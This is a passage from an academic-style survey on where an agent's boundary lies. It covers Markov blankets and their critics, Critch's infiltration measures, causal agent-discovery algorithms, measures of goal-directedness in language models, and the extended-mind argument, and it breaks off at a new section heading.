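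A more detailed model can put the hammer outside again. If the graph includes the stretching of the tendon, which comes between the hammer and the neurons, that stretching takes the hammer's place in the blanket. But this repair supports another of their objections, that the blanket's position depends on how much detail the modeller includes. A modeller can keep adding causes closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The right level of detail depends on the data and the question, so we can't tell from the graph alone where the patient ends.

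Adding the free energy principle doesn't help much, in Bruineberg and colleagues' view, because too many things satisfy it. Researchers have described a steam engine's speed governor and the Earth's climate as systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that theorists must either use Markov blankets as a technical tool that settles no questions about real boundaries, or argue separately that the world has the structure their models give it.

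The journal published dozens of commentaries on the paper. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but reject the sharp division. They argue that a scientist can start with a blanket as a tool and then add features of the real boundary, such as the processes by which a cell rebuilds its membrane. These additions commit the scientist to increasingly specific claims about mechanisms and move the model gradually towards realism. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that the blanket contributes nothing beyond these added assumptions, but Seth and colleagues reply that it still specifies the part of the model that deals with boundaries. Another commentator argues that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to yield a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary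 nor a reason to regard blankets as mere tools.

These replies defend blankets as a useful tool better than as a way to find agents. If a biologist includes the membrane in a model because she already knows it matters, its place in the model is not independent evidence about where the cell ends. Engineers may not need to settle the dispute. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), a paper on product design, distinguishes the mathematics of blankets, Friston's physical reading of them, and the algorithms that detect them, and notes that its derivations use only the mathematics and the algorithms.

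Markov blankets leave the modeller less choice about where to draw the boundary. Once someone has fixed the variables, their probabilities and which variables are inside, the position of the smallest blanket is a matter of fact. Friston had to specify all three before he could calculate the blanket in his simulated primordial soup.

### Critch's boundaries

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapts the Markov blanket for AI alignment. The definition applies to living systems, in which he includes communities as well as organisms. It divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts: the viscera (V), which are the system's interior; the active boundary (A), made up of the boundary features that the viscera mostly control; the passive boundary (P), made up of those that the environment mostly controls; and the environment (E).

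Each moment produces the next, so influence runs forward in time. In an ideal boundary, the environment affects the next state of the viscera and active boundary only through P, and the viscera affect the next state of the environment and passive boundary only through A. Real boundaries fall short of this, and Critch measures by how much:

Infiltration at time t = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

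Exfiltration at time t = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Eₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state gives. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Taking the average or maximum over time gives a single figure for each. In the example with the shortcut, if E is the environment, S the passive boundary and M the next state of the viscera, the shortcut causes infiltration of about 0.02 bits per step.

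Unlike the ordinary definition of a Markov blanket, these measures are directional. The ordinary equation stays the same if M and E are swapped, so it doesn't identify which side does the sensing.

A sealed box would satisfy the definition so far, so Critch adds a decision rule. The rule takes the current state of V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next state of V and A. It leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Its error at each step is the gap between its probabilities and the true ones, which can be measured by how much the system's behaviour would surprise someone who relied on the rule. A low error doesn't mean that the decisions are good, since a rule that exactly describes a terrible chess player has zero error.

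The decision rule must also lead to choices that keep it accurate. If a system's choices destroy its boundary, the rule will soon stop describing anything, and its total error over time will be high. Critch therefore defines a living system, in a deliberately circular way, as one whose decisions preserve the features that make it a living system, including the decision rule. Survival also depends on the environment, so Critch defines a matching rule for it, which is accurate when exfiltration is zero. Critch rejects Friston's assumption that living things minimise free energy, partly because many organisms settle for what is good enough. Critch also hopes that respect for boundaries can become a rule for how AI systems treat people.

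Infiltration gives a reason to place the coding agent's memory file on one side of the boundary or the other. If the file belongs to the viscera and the user edits it by hand, the edit changes the agent's interior without passing through the messages and tool results that make up its passive boundary, which counts as infiltration. If the file belongs to the environment, the edit reaches the model only when a command reads the file, so there is no infiltration. A file that other people often rewrite therefore fits better outside. But if only the model writes to the file, neither placement has to cause infiltration, and the measure doesn't decide between them.

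Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames Critch compares with this theory, welcomed it in a comment on Critch's post but objected to several details. Garrabrant questioned the clean split of the boundary into active and passive parts, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors, could measure how much each side controls a feature, and that each feature could then be assigned to one part or the other. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a split but doubted that the two parts would be natural categories. Garrabrant also thinks the boundary should belong to both the agent and the environment, and that it is a mistake to build the theory on physical variables that persist from one moment to the next.

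### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat raised a different objection, which Demski set out in 2023. In a causal graph of the physical world, each variable describes what is happening at a particular place and time. Suppose a robot on the middle square of a row of three moves left if a light is green and right if it is red, and each colour is equally likely. A set of variables that covers only the left square after the move misses the robot half the time. A set that covers both outer squares always contains the robot, but also a square without it. So no fixed set of variables encloses the whole robot and nothing else whichever way it moves.

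Waiting to see what happens before drawing the blanket doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by probabilities before the outcome is known. Once every value is known, any set of variables is trivially a blanket, since no further information can change what an observer expects. A fixed set of variables can serve as the blanket only for something that stays still or follows a predictable path, and almost anything worth calling an agent moves in response to what it senses. A modeller could include a variable for "the state of the robot, wherever it is", but defining that variable requires having already identified the agent.

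John Wentworth, another researcher who uses blankets to study agents, replied that a blanket can be any quantity that depends on the variables in the graph, not just a set of those variables. The temperature of the robot's surface is such a quantity, even though the squares that determine it change from moment to moment. Wentworth conceded that the simple picture still doesn't explain where the agent is. Demski thought Wentworth had conceded too much, because we can know that surface temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

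Demski accepted that the original argument had assumed a close fit between blankets and causal graphs. He pointed out that without this fit, it is unclear which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs, because an arbitrary function of the variables in a causal graph has no arrows of its own. Critch's distinction between active and passive boundaries depends on this information. One suggested repair is to build a second, higher-level causal model in which the robot's surface is a variable, and to require that each intervention in that model correspond to an intervention on the underlying squares. That would restore the arrows, but somebody would still have to find the right higher-level variables.

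### Finding blankets in data

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for moving blankets. Beck and Ramstead agree with critics that blankets are too common to define objects, since every particle has one at every instant. Their algorithm therefore favors the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Ramstead has long defended the free energy principle, which makes his use of a criterion beyond the blanket to define objects significant.

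The algorithm labels each observed element as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. An element must become part of the boundary before it can move from object to environment. The algorithm also fits a few hidden variables that summarise how the elements under each label behave together. The object's and environment's variables can affect each other only through the boundary's variables. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the result with the best statistical score. In three of the systems, the algorithm looked for a single object.

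| System | Object | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on a swing | The moving balls, on whichever side they are | Balls at the moment of impact |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back edges of the burning zone |
| The Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that switches between two loops | The path while near the left loop | The path while crossing between loops |

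The fuse result answers part of Eisenstat's objection, because the flame travels while each piece of the fuse stays in place. An older method with a fixed blanket always picked out the middle ball of the cradle, no matter how the balls moved. The fourth system was a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five, which corresponded to an early disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus.

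The results also show how loosely the word "object" applies. In some runs with the cradle, the algorithm labelled the stationary balls as boundary, and a swinging ball as environment on the left and object on the right. The Lorenz attractor has only one moving point, so the "object" is a phase of its motion. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels have no metaphysical significance and are good if they help people predict and compress data. They warn that this version of the algorithm, which assumes linear dynamics, divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on to predict them. Of the four systems, only the simulated cell might count as an agent.

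Gunnar Zarncke's method, released in December 2025, looks for agents specifically. It takes unlabelled records of many variables over time, discards inactive ones and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks less than a chosen threshold. If the test fails, the method tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it classifies each group's variables as internal, sensory or active. Zarncke tried it on simulated worlds of simple controllers, where the correct answer was known.

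When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the method quickly merged them into one. It also grouped solar panels in different places into a single agent, because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. The case resembles the question that Demski and Garrabrant raise about two robots with the same code and experiences, except that here a statistical rule counts the panels as one agent. That answer would not help anyone who needs to know how many AI systems are running or which of them to switch off.

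The method also needs a lot of data and misclassifies variables that rarely change. The most serious difficulty for AI systems is that the method can put the boundary in the wrong place when the data omit a common cause. A language model may run on several computers and depend on human operators, and few data sets would include all of them. Zarncke says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

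### Memory and causal blankets

Ordinary blankets have trouble with memory. Return to the example without the shortcut, and suppose that the sensor goes blank after M has copied it, while E stays as it was. M and E still share 0.32 bits, but the blank sensor now reveals nothing about either, so the leak is the full 0.32 bits. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, state the general point as an inequality. If the sensory states S and active states A form a perfect blanket at each moment, then

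I(M; E) ≤ I(M; S, A)

If the boundary is a Markov blanket, the agent's internal states can't hold more information about the environment than they hold about the boundary's current state. This rules out old memories of the environment that aren't reflected in the agent's current sensations or actions. A language model whose training data included the code repository has such memories, because its weights hold information about the repository before it reads any files.

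Rosas and colleagues propose a blanket based on how the past predicts the future. They start with two interacting processes, X and Y, which might be an agent and its environment. Two histories of X belong in the same group if, for any given past of Y, they lead to the same predictions about Y's next step. The active variable is the group that X's actual history belongs to. For example, if the repository responds only to the latest command, all the coding agent's histories that end in the same command belong together, even if its memories differ. The sensory variable groups Y's histories in the same way, by what they predict about X. Together, the two variables form the causal blanket.

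"Causal Blankets: Theory and Algorithmic Framework" proves that every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in how it is written down. Unlike Friston's original approach, the proof doesn't require the system to have settled into a steady state. Because the result applies to any pair, including the left and right halves of a desk, someone has to decide where to divide the world before calculating the blanket.

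The theory does offer a way to compare divisions. The next steps of the two processes may be correlated even when both pasts are known, and the causal blanket can't account for this remaining correlation. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a large remaining correlation is a sign that the system doesn't divide well into an agent and an environment. It can also arise because the measurements are too far apart in time, so that one side has already responded to the other between two readings.

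Despite their name, causal blankets are based on predictions from observed data. Rosas and colleagues note that these predictions show what would happen under an intervention only if every relevant variable has been observed. Otherwise, a hidden cause that affects X first and Y later can look like an action of X on Y.

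## The boundary as something found by intervention

The causal account of the boundary relies on experiments in which the experimenter sets a variable directly. The experimenter then knows what caused the variable's value, and so avoids mistaking a hidden cause for an agent's influence. The account also sorts a model's variables into choices, goals and everything else, which is meant to remove the need to say in advance which variables are inside the agent.

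*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise, so observing its ordinary behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent.

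### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets some cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

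P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If q falls to 0.1, the two success rates swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. It should also go left if q is unchanged but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If both change, right is the better choice again.

These experiments change the rules that connect D, X and U, so Kenton and colleagues give each of these object-level variables a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that produces it. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, and Ũ is the usual location of the cheese. In the mechanised causal graph, arrows run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃ because the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the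 physical law that makes high places colder is the same in every country. Agents violate this assumption because an agent's decision rule depends on the rules that govern the consequences of its decisions.

Repeated trials make the two kinds of variable easier to tell apart. If the experimenter changes the cheese's usual location for all trials, the intervention is on the mechanism Ũ, and the mouse can learn the new pattern. If the experimenter instead changes the outcome of one trial after the mouse has settled into a habit, the intervention is on U, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. An experimenter who made only one-off changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse, like the rock, does not adapt.

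The mouse responds to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting cheese. The experimenter could show this by giving the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up, and letting it learn this. Its position would no longer affect its chance of getting cheese, so it would stop responding to changes in the ice. No such experiment removes its response to the cheese, because nothing in the model comes after U. But the mouse would stop responding to the cheese if its choice no longer affected where it went.

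An arrow that behaves like the one from Ũ to D̃ is a terminal edge. In general, an arrow from mechanism W̃ to mechanism Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any other object-level variable, which suggests that W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects any other object-level variable, which suggests that V adapts because of its consequences.

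### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these ideas into two algorithms, one of which draws the graph. For each pair of variables, it holds all other variables fixed, changes one of the pair and draws an arrow if the other responds. It then tests which arrows between mechanisms are terminal by cutting object-level connections, as in the mouse example.

The other algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and as a utility (something an agent is trying to increase) if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. It labels every other variable as chance. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃, so the algorithm labels the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the mouse's position as chance. If no mechanism responds to any other,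 the algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each | Two agents with the same goal |
| Every agent knows about changes to the mechanisms and makes the best choice in every situation | A mouse that learns badly |
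| An agent always breaks ties between equally good rules in the same way | A mouse that changes its habits for no reason |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges | Anything else that adapts because of its consequences |
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any fixed way | A law of physics |

The algorithm relies heavily on the fourth assumption, because it rules out anything that adapts as an agent does without being one. The fifth is often unrealistic outside a simulation. An engineer can change what a coding agent's tools do, but can't make its user respond to messages in every way the experiments require. Weaker conditions are enough to find an agent's decisions, but the algorithm may then also label other variables as decisions.

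The result doesn't directly show which physical parts belong to an agent. If the coding agent's decision is its next tool call, the decision rule is whatever determines how that call depends on what the system has observed. The weights help determine this dependence, and so does the harness, because it controls what text the weights receive. A modeller still has to decide whether to treat the two as one mechanism.

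### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known how the heater would work, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

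The same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the trained policy is frozen and doesn't respond if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

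This extends the agent's boundary in time as well as space. The agent that includes a thermostat also includes its engineers, who may have retired years ago, and the agent that includes a frozen policy also includes a training run that is over. That boundary helps explain why a device behaves as it does, but it is less useful for predicting what the device will do if its surroundings change, because the parts that could have adapted are no longer active.

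### Adapting within a context

*Discovering Agents* appeared before language models were widely used as agents, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts its definition for AI systems in general, as an account of "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences. A language model's weights are usually frozen during a task, so by the reasoning above the weights alone are not an agent. But the results of past actions stay in the context and can affect what the model does next. If a command that used to save files starts deleting them, a coding agent that reads the results may switch to a different command without any change to its weights.

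One of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a bandit algorithm, supports counting this as adaptation. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its choice in the second round depends on what happened in the first, and Kenton and colleagues treat this dependence as part of its decision rule for the second round. When they merge the two rounds into one, the graph has a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the bandit's decision rule, so their agent-finding algorithm detects an agent. The derivation does not require the bandit to store what it learns in weights, so a running context could store it instead.

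A modeller could instead treat everything in the context as an observation. The language model would then be a single rule for turning histories into actions, and it would stay the same whatever the commands do. The dispute is about how to label the context, but it is a factual question whether the system acts differently in the same present situation if its earlier actions had different effects. A simple thermostat responds to 15°C the same way whatever the heater did an hour ago, while a coding agent may respond differently to the same request after a command has failed.

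Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, provide some evidence on how a frozen model responds to changed consequences. They gave text mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model. In 100 runs with a locked door blocking the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In another 100 runs with no door, where the key was useless, the model picked it up only 17% of the time. The model was still drawn to the key, since 75% of its mistaken moves in the mazes without a door were towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in about two thirds of runs.

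The same weights produced very different behaviour when the key stopped being useful. But the model could see the whole maze, and its instructions explained keys and doors, so it could have used a fixed rule learned in training. Rotating or reflecting the mazes made no significant difference to its performance, but those changes didn't alter what each move did. A stricter test would secretly swap the effects of two moves, such as up and down, and see whether the model adjusted.

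In one experiment reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers changed the context by combining the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning that a model had written for another. They tested 396 such pairs. The paper concludes that reasoning text has a substantial causal influence on the model's decision, and that this influence weakens as the model comes to prefer an action more strongly. The context therefore helps to cause decisions, but the experiment doesn't determine whether to call it an observation or part of the decision rule.

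*Position* (2025), a paper on how language model agents differ from ordinary agents, objects that adding context leaves the underlying model stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between calls. Someone who shortens or rearranges the text can erase or reverse earlier decisions, which makes it hard to track one agent's boundaries over time. This is a good reason not to treat the weights as an agent that learns. But the causal definition doesn't require an agent to last. The weights and running context together can meet it while the context survives, provided that this system responds to changes in the effects of its actions. The harness decides what stays in the context, so the smallest system that adapts may include part of the harness.

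### One agent or several

The number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has two components. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses these predictions to choose one. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the real reward. The actor's utility is y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(r − y)², where r is the real reward, so it is highest when the prediction is accurate.

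Suppose an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two available actions but holds the critic's predictions fixed. The actor keeps choosing the action that used to be better, because it responds only to the critic, while the critic responds to the world. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms therefore find two agents with different goals, neither of which is trying to maximise the real reward. A coarser model with only the action, the state and the reward contains one agent, which is trying to maximise the reward. Kenton and colleagues call both models accurate. They reject a third, which includes the actor and the critic but treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

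They don't explain what makes the coarse model legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, fill this gap with a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model preserves the causal relationships of a detailed one. By this standard, the single agent is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic. More generally, they treat a group as one agent if its behaviour can be successfully predicted by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. They apply the idea to voting systems, and to the concern that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that none of its members has.

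A constant utility function is consistent with any behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. The rock would fail this test because it behaves the same way whatever the width of the pipe.

Two agents with the same utility cause a different problem. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot that both benefit when the human's preferences are satisfied. The human knows these preferences, and the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Each makes two decisions that affect the shared utility. The algorithm links all four decisions to that utility and assigns them to a single agent. The same could happen with the coding agent and its user if both were trying only to get the program working.

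Kenton and colleagues consider this answer wrong. They think the graph of mechanisms is correct and the mistake comes from the labelling step, and they suggest that a future version could separate the human from the robot by what each remembers when making a decision. By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, though, it might be legitimate to treat a well-coordinated human and robot as one collective agent.

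The algorithm can also miss agents. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's utility. One of them can affect its own utility only through how the other responds to its policy, as when someone makes a threat to change another person's behaviour. The algorithm labels this agent's decision as chance.

### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues say that classifying a variable as a decision, a utility or chance is meaningful only relative to the other variables in the model. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or incorrect. Three modellers who include different parts of this process get different classifications.

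| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of the three is mistaken. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism includes the design process, so the thermometer appears to adapt to what counts as a correct reading. If the model leaves out correctness, the designer appears to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake. Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame, partly on the basis of Kenton and colleagues' statement. But the results are also consistent with each other, since each follows from the same facts about how the designer would respond to changes.

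Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and change. This is difficult with language models, because the same output can be a different action in different contexts. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), a model plays a text game by choosing a numbered option. Option 2 is courageous in one situation and not in another. An experimenter who uses the number as the action variable might miss a consistent preference for courage, or mistake a change in numbering for a change in policy.

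Other causal measures also require someone to choose the boundary first. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes a profile of agency that uses random interventions to measure how an agent and its environment affect each other. An observer specifies these two subsystems in advance, and the profile measures agency in their interaction. It can therefore help to assess a boundary that someone has already proposed.

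### Agents and devices

An older approach needs no interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on Dennett's idea that treating some systems as agents helps us to predict them. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description gives the system's response to each input, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

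P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each term on the right is an average over many possible goals or devices. A description that assigns the behaviour a higher probability also allows a shorter record of it, so the comparison tests whether a goal compresses the behaviour better than a list of responses does.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on the cell in front and the previous move. The agents head for a balloon and sometimes make mistakes. The table gives −ln P(behaviour) for each description, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

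| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

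When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the agent description makes its path about 900 times as probable as the device description does. When the triangle switches balloons, the result depends on the observer's assumptions. If the agent descriptions don't allow for a change of goal, their score, where higher means a worse fit, rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the triangle looks like a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the probability subjective.

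Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. A system with only a few possible behaviours, such as a mouse that goes left or right once, is so simple to describe that attributing a goal to it can't shorten the description. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake a lucky rock for an agent.

The two approaches also classify AlphaGo's policy network differently. This is a frozen neural network that chooses moves in the board game Go. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short, which makes a strong case for describing the network as an agent. By the causal definition, the network is not an agent without its training process. The better description depends on the prediction someone needs. Assuming that the network wants to win predicts its moves well in ordinary games,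 but if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing to win by the old rules. Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system and its inputs and outputs are already clear, so their method does not locate the system's boundary.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.

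In their version of the mouse example, there is no ice and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The method predicts that the mouse will choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. It uses whichever β predicts the mouse best. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities minus the logarithm of a random guess:

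(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to four squares, the best policy's score fell to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. But when the method searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was pursuing a narrower, harder goal.

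MacDermott and colleagues also criticise Kenton and colleagues' earlier definition for requiring the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms without saying what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse's situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them, even though the two are essentially the same causal model. Without a criterion for mechanisms, it is also unclear whether a language model's context belongs to its decision rule.

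The score has weaknesses. A system that always acts in the same way gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to its actions, because its goal could be to perform those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the modeller draws the agent's boundary around the coding agent's weights, they therefore have to include things that the text affects, such as the repository, to learn anything useful about the weights' goals. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations that the system normally meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish a true goal from one that merely coincides with it in those situations.

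In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such score is objective. Their example is a mouse that may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or just not to be hungry. Experiments such as replacing the cheese with other food could distinguish some of these goals, but each experiment needs a new variable, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best choice depends on its guess about the other, and the calculations quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score similarly, as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

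A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of several earlier measures, including those of Kenton and MacDermott. Their alternative compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

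For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm and the model achieves 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task separately, such as measuring a block with an unreliable ruler. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements before building. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only a little. These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

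The distinction between goals and abilities also matters for the causal test. If a coding agent keeps using a command that has started deleting files, it may be indifferent to the result or unable to recognise what has changed. Kenton and colleagues' second assumption rules out this ambiguity by requiring that agents know about every change and respond in the best way, but an experimenter testing a real system has to check both conditions.

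## The boundary as a functional unit that can include tools

The causal account offers a way to find an agent's decisions, but it doesn't settle which physical parts belong to the agent. Some philosophers of mind think a part belongs if it plays the right role in the agent's thinking, wherever it is. They developed this view for people who use notebooks and calculators, and others now use similar reasoning to ask what a language-model agent consists of.

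### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and the only difference they can find between the implant and the computer is their location.

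"The Extended Mind" argues that if something outside the head works in a way we would readily call cognitive if it were inside, then it is part of the cognitive process. Later writers call this the parity principle.

Their best-known example extends the principle from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. The argument about Otto has five steps:

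1. What makes stored information a belief is its role: it is there when the person needs it, and it guides what the person does.
2. Inga's memory of the address plays this role, so she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, in every respect that matters.
4. Being inside or outside the skin is not in itself a respect that matters.
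5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the notebook entry is part of that belief.

Clark and Chalmers defend the third step by responding to differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga's memory is also vulnerable, because a surgeon could tamper with her brain. Reading is slower than remembering, but a woman with an unusually slow memory would still have beliefs. Otto has to look at the page, whereas Inga recalls the address directly. Clark and Chalmers reply that counting Otto's looking as perception assumes that the notebook is outside him, which is the point at issue. They also imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly from the skin inwards but whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin goes to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

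Otto's notebook is a clear case of a tool that counts as part of its user's mind because it has four features that not every notebook has. He rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers are confident that the first three features matter but unsure about past acceptance, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

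### Coupled to a mind or part of one

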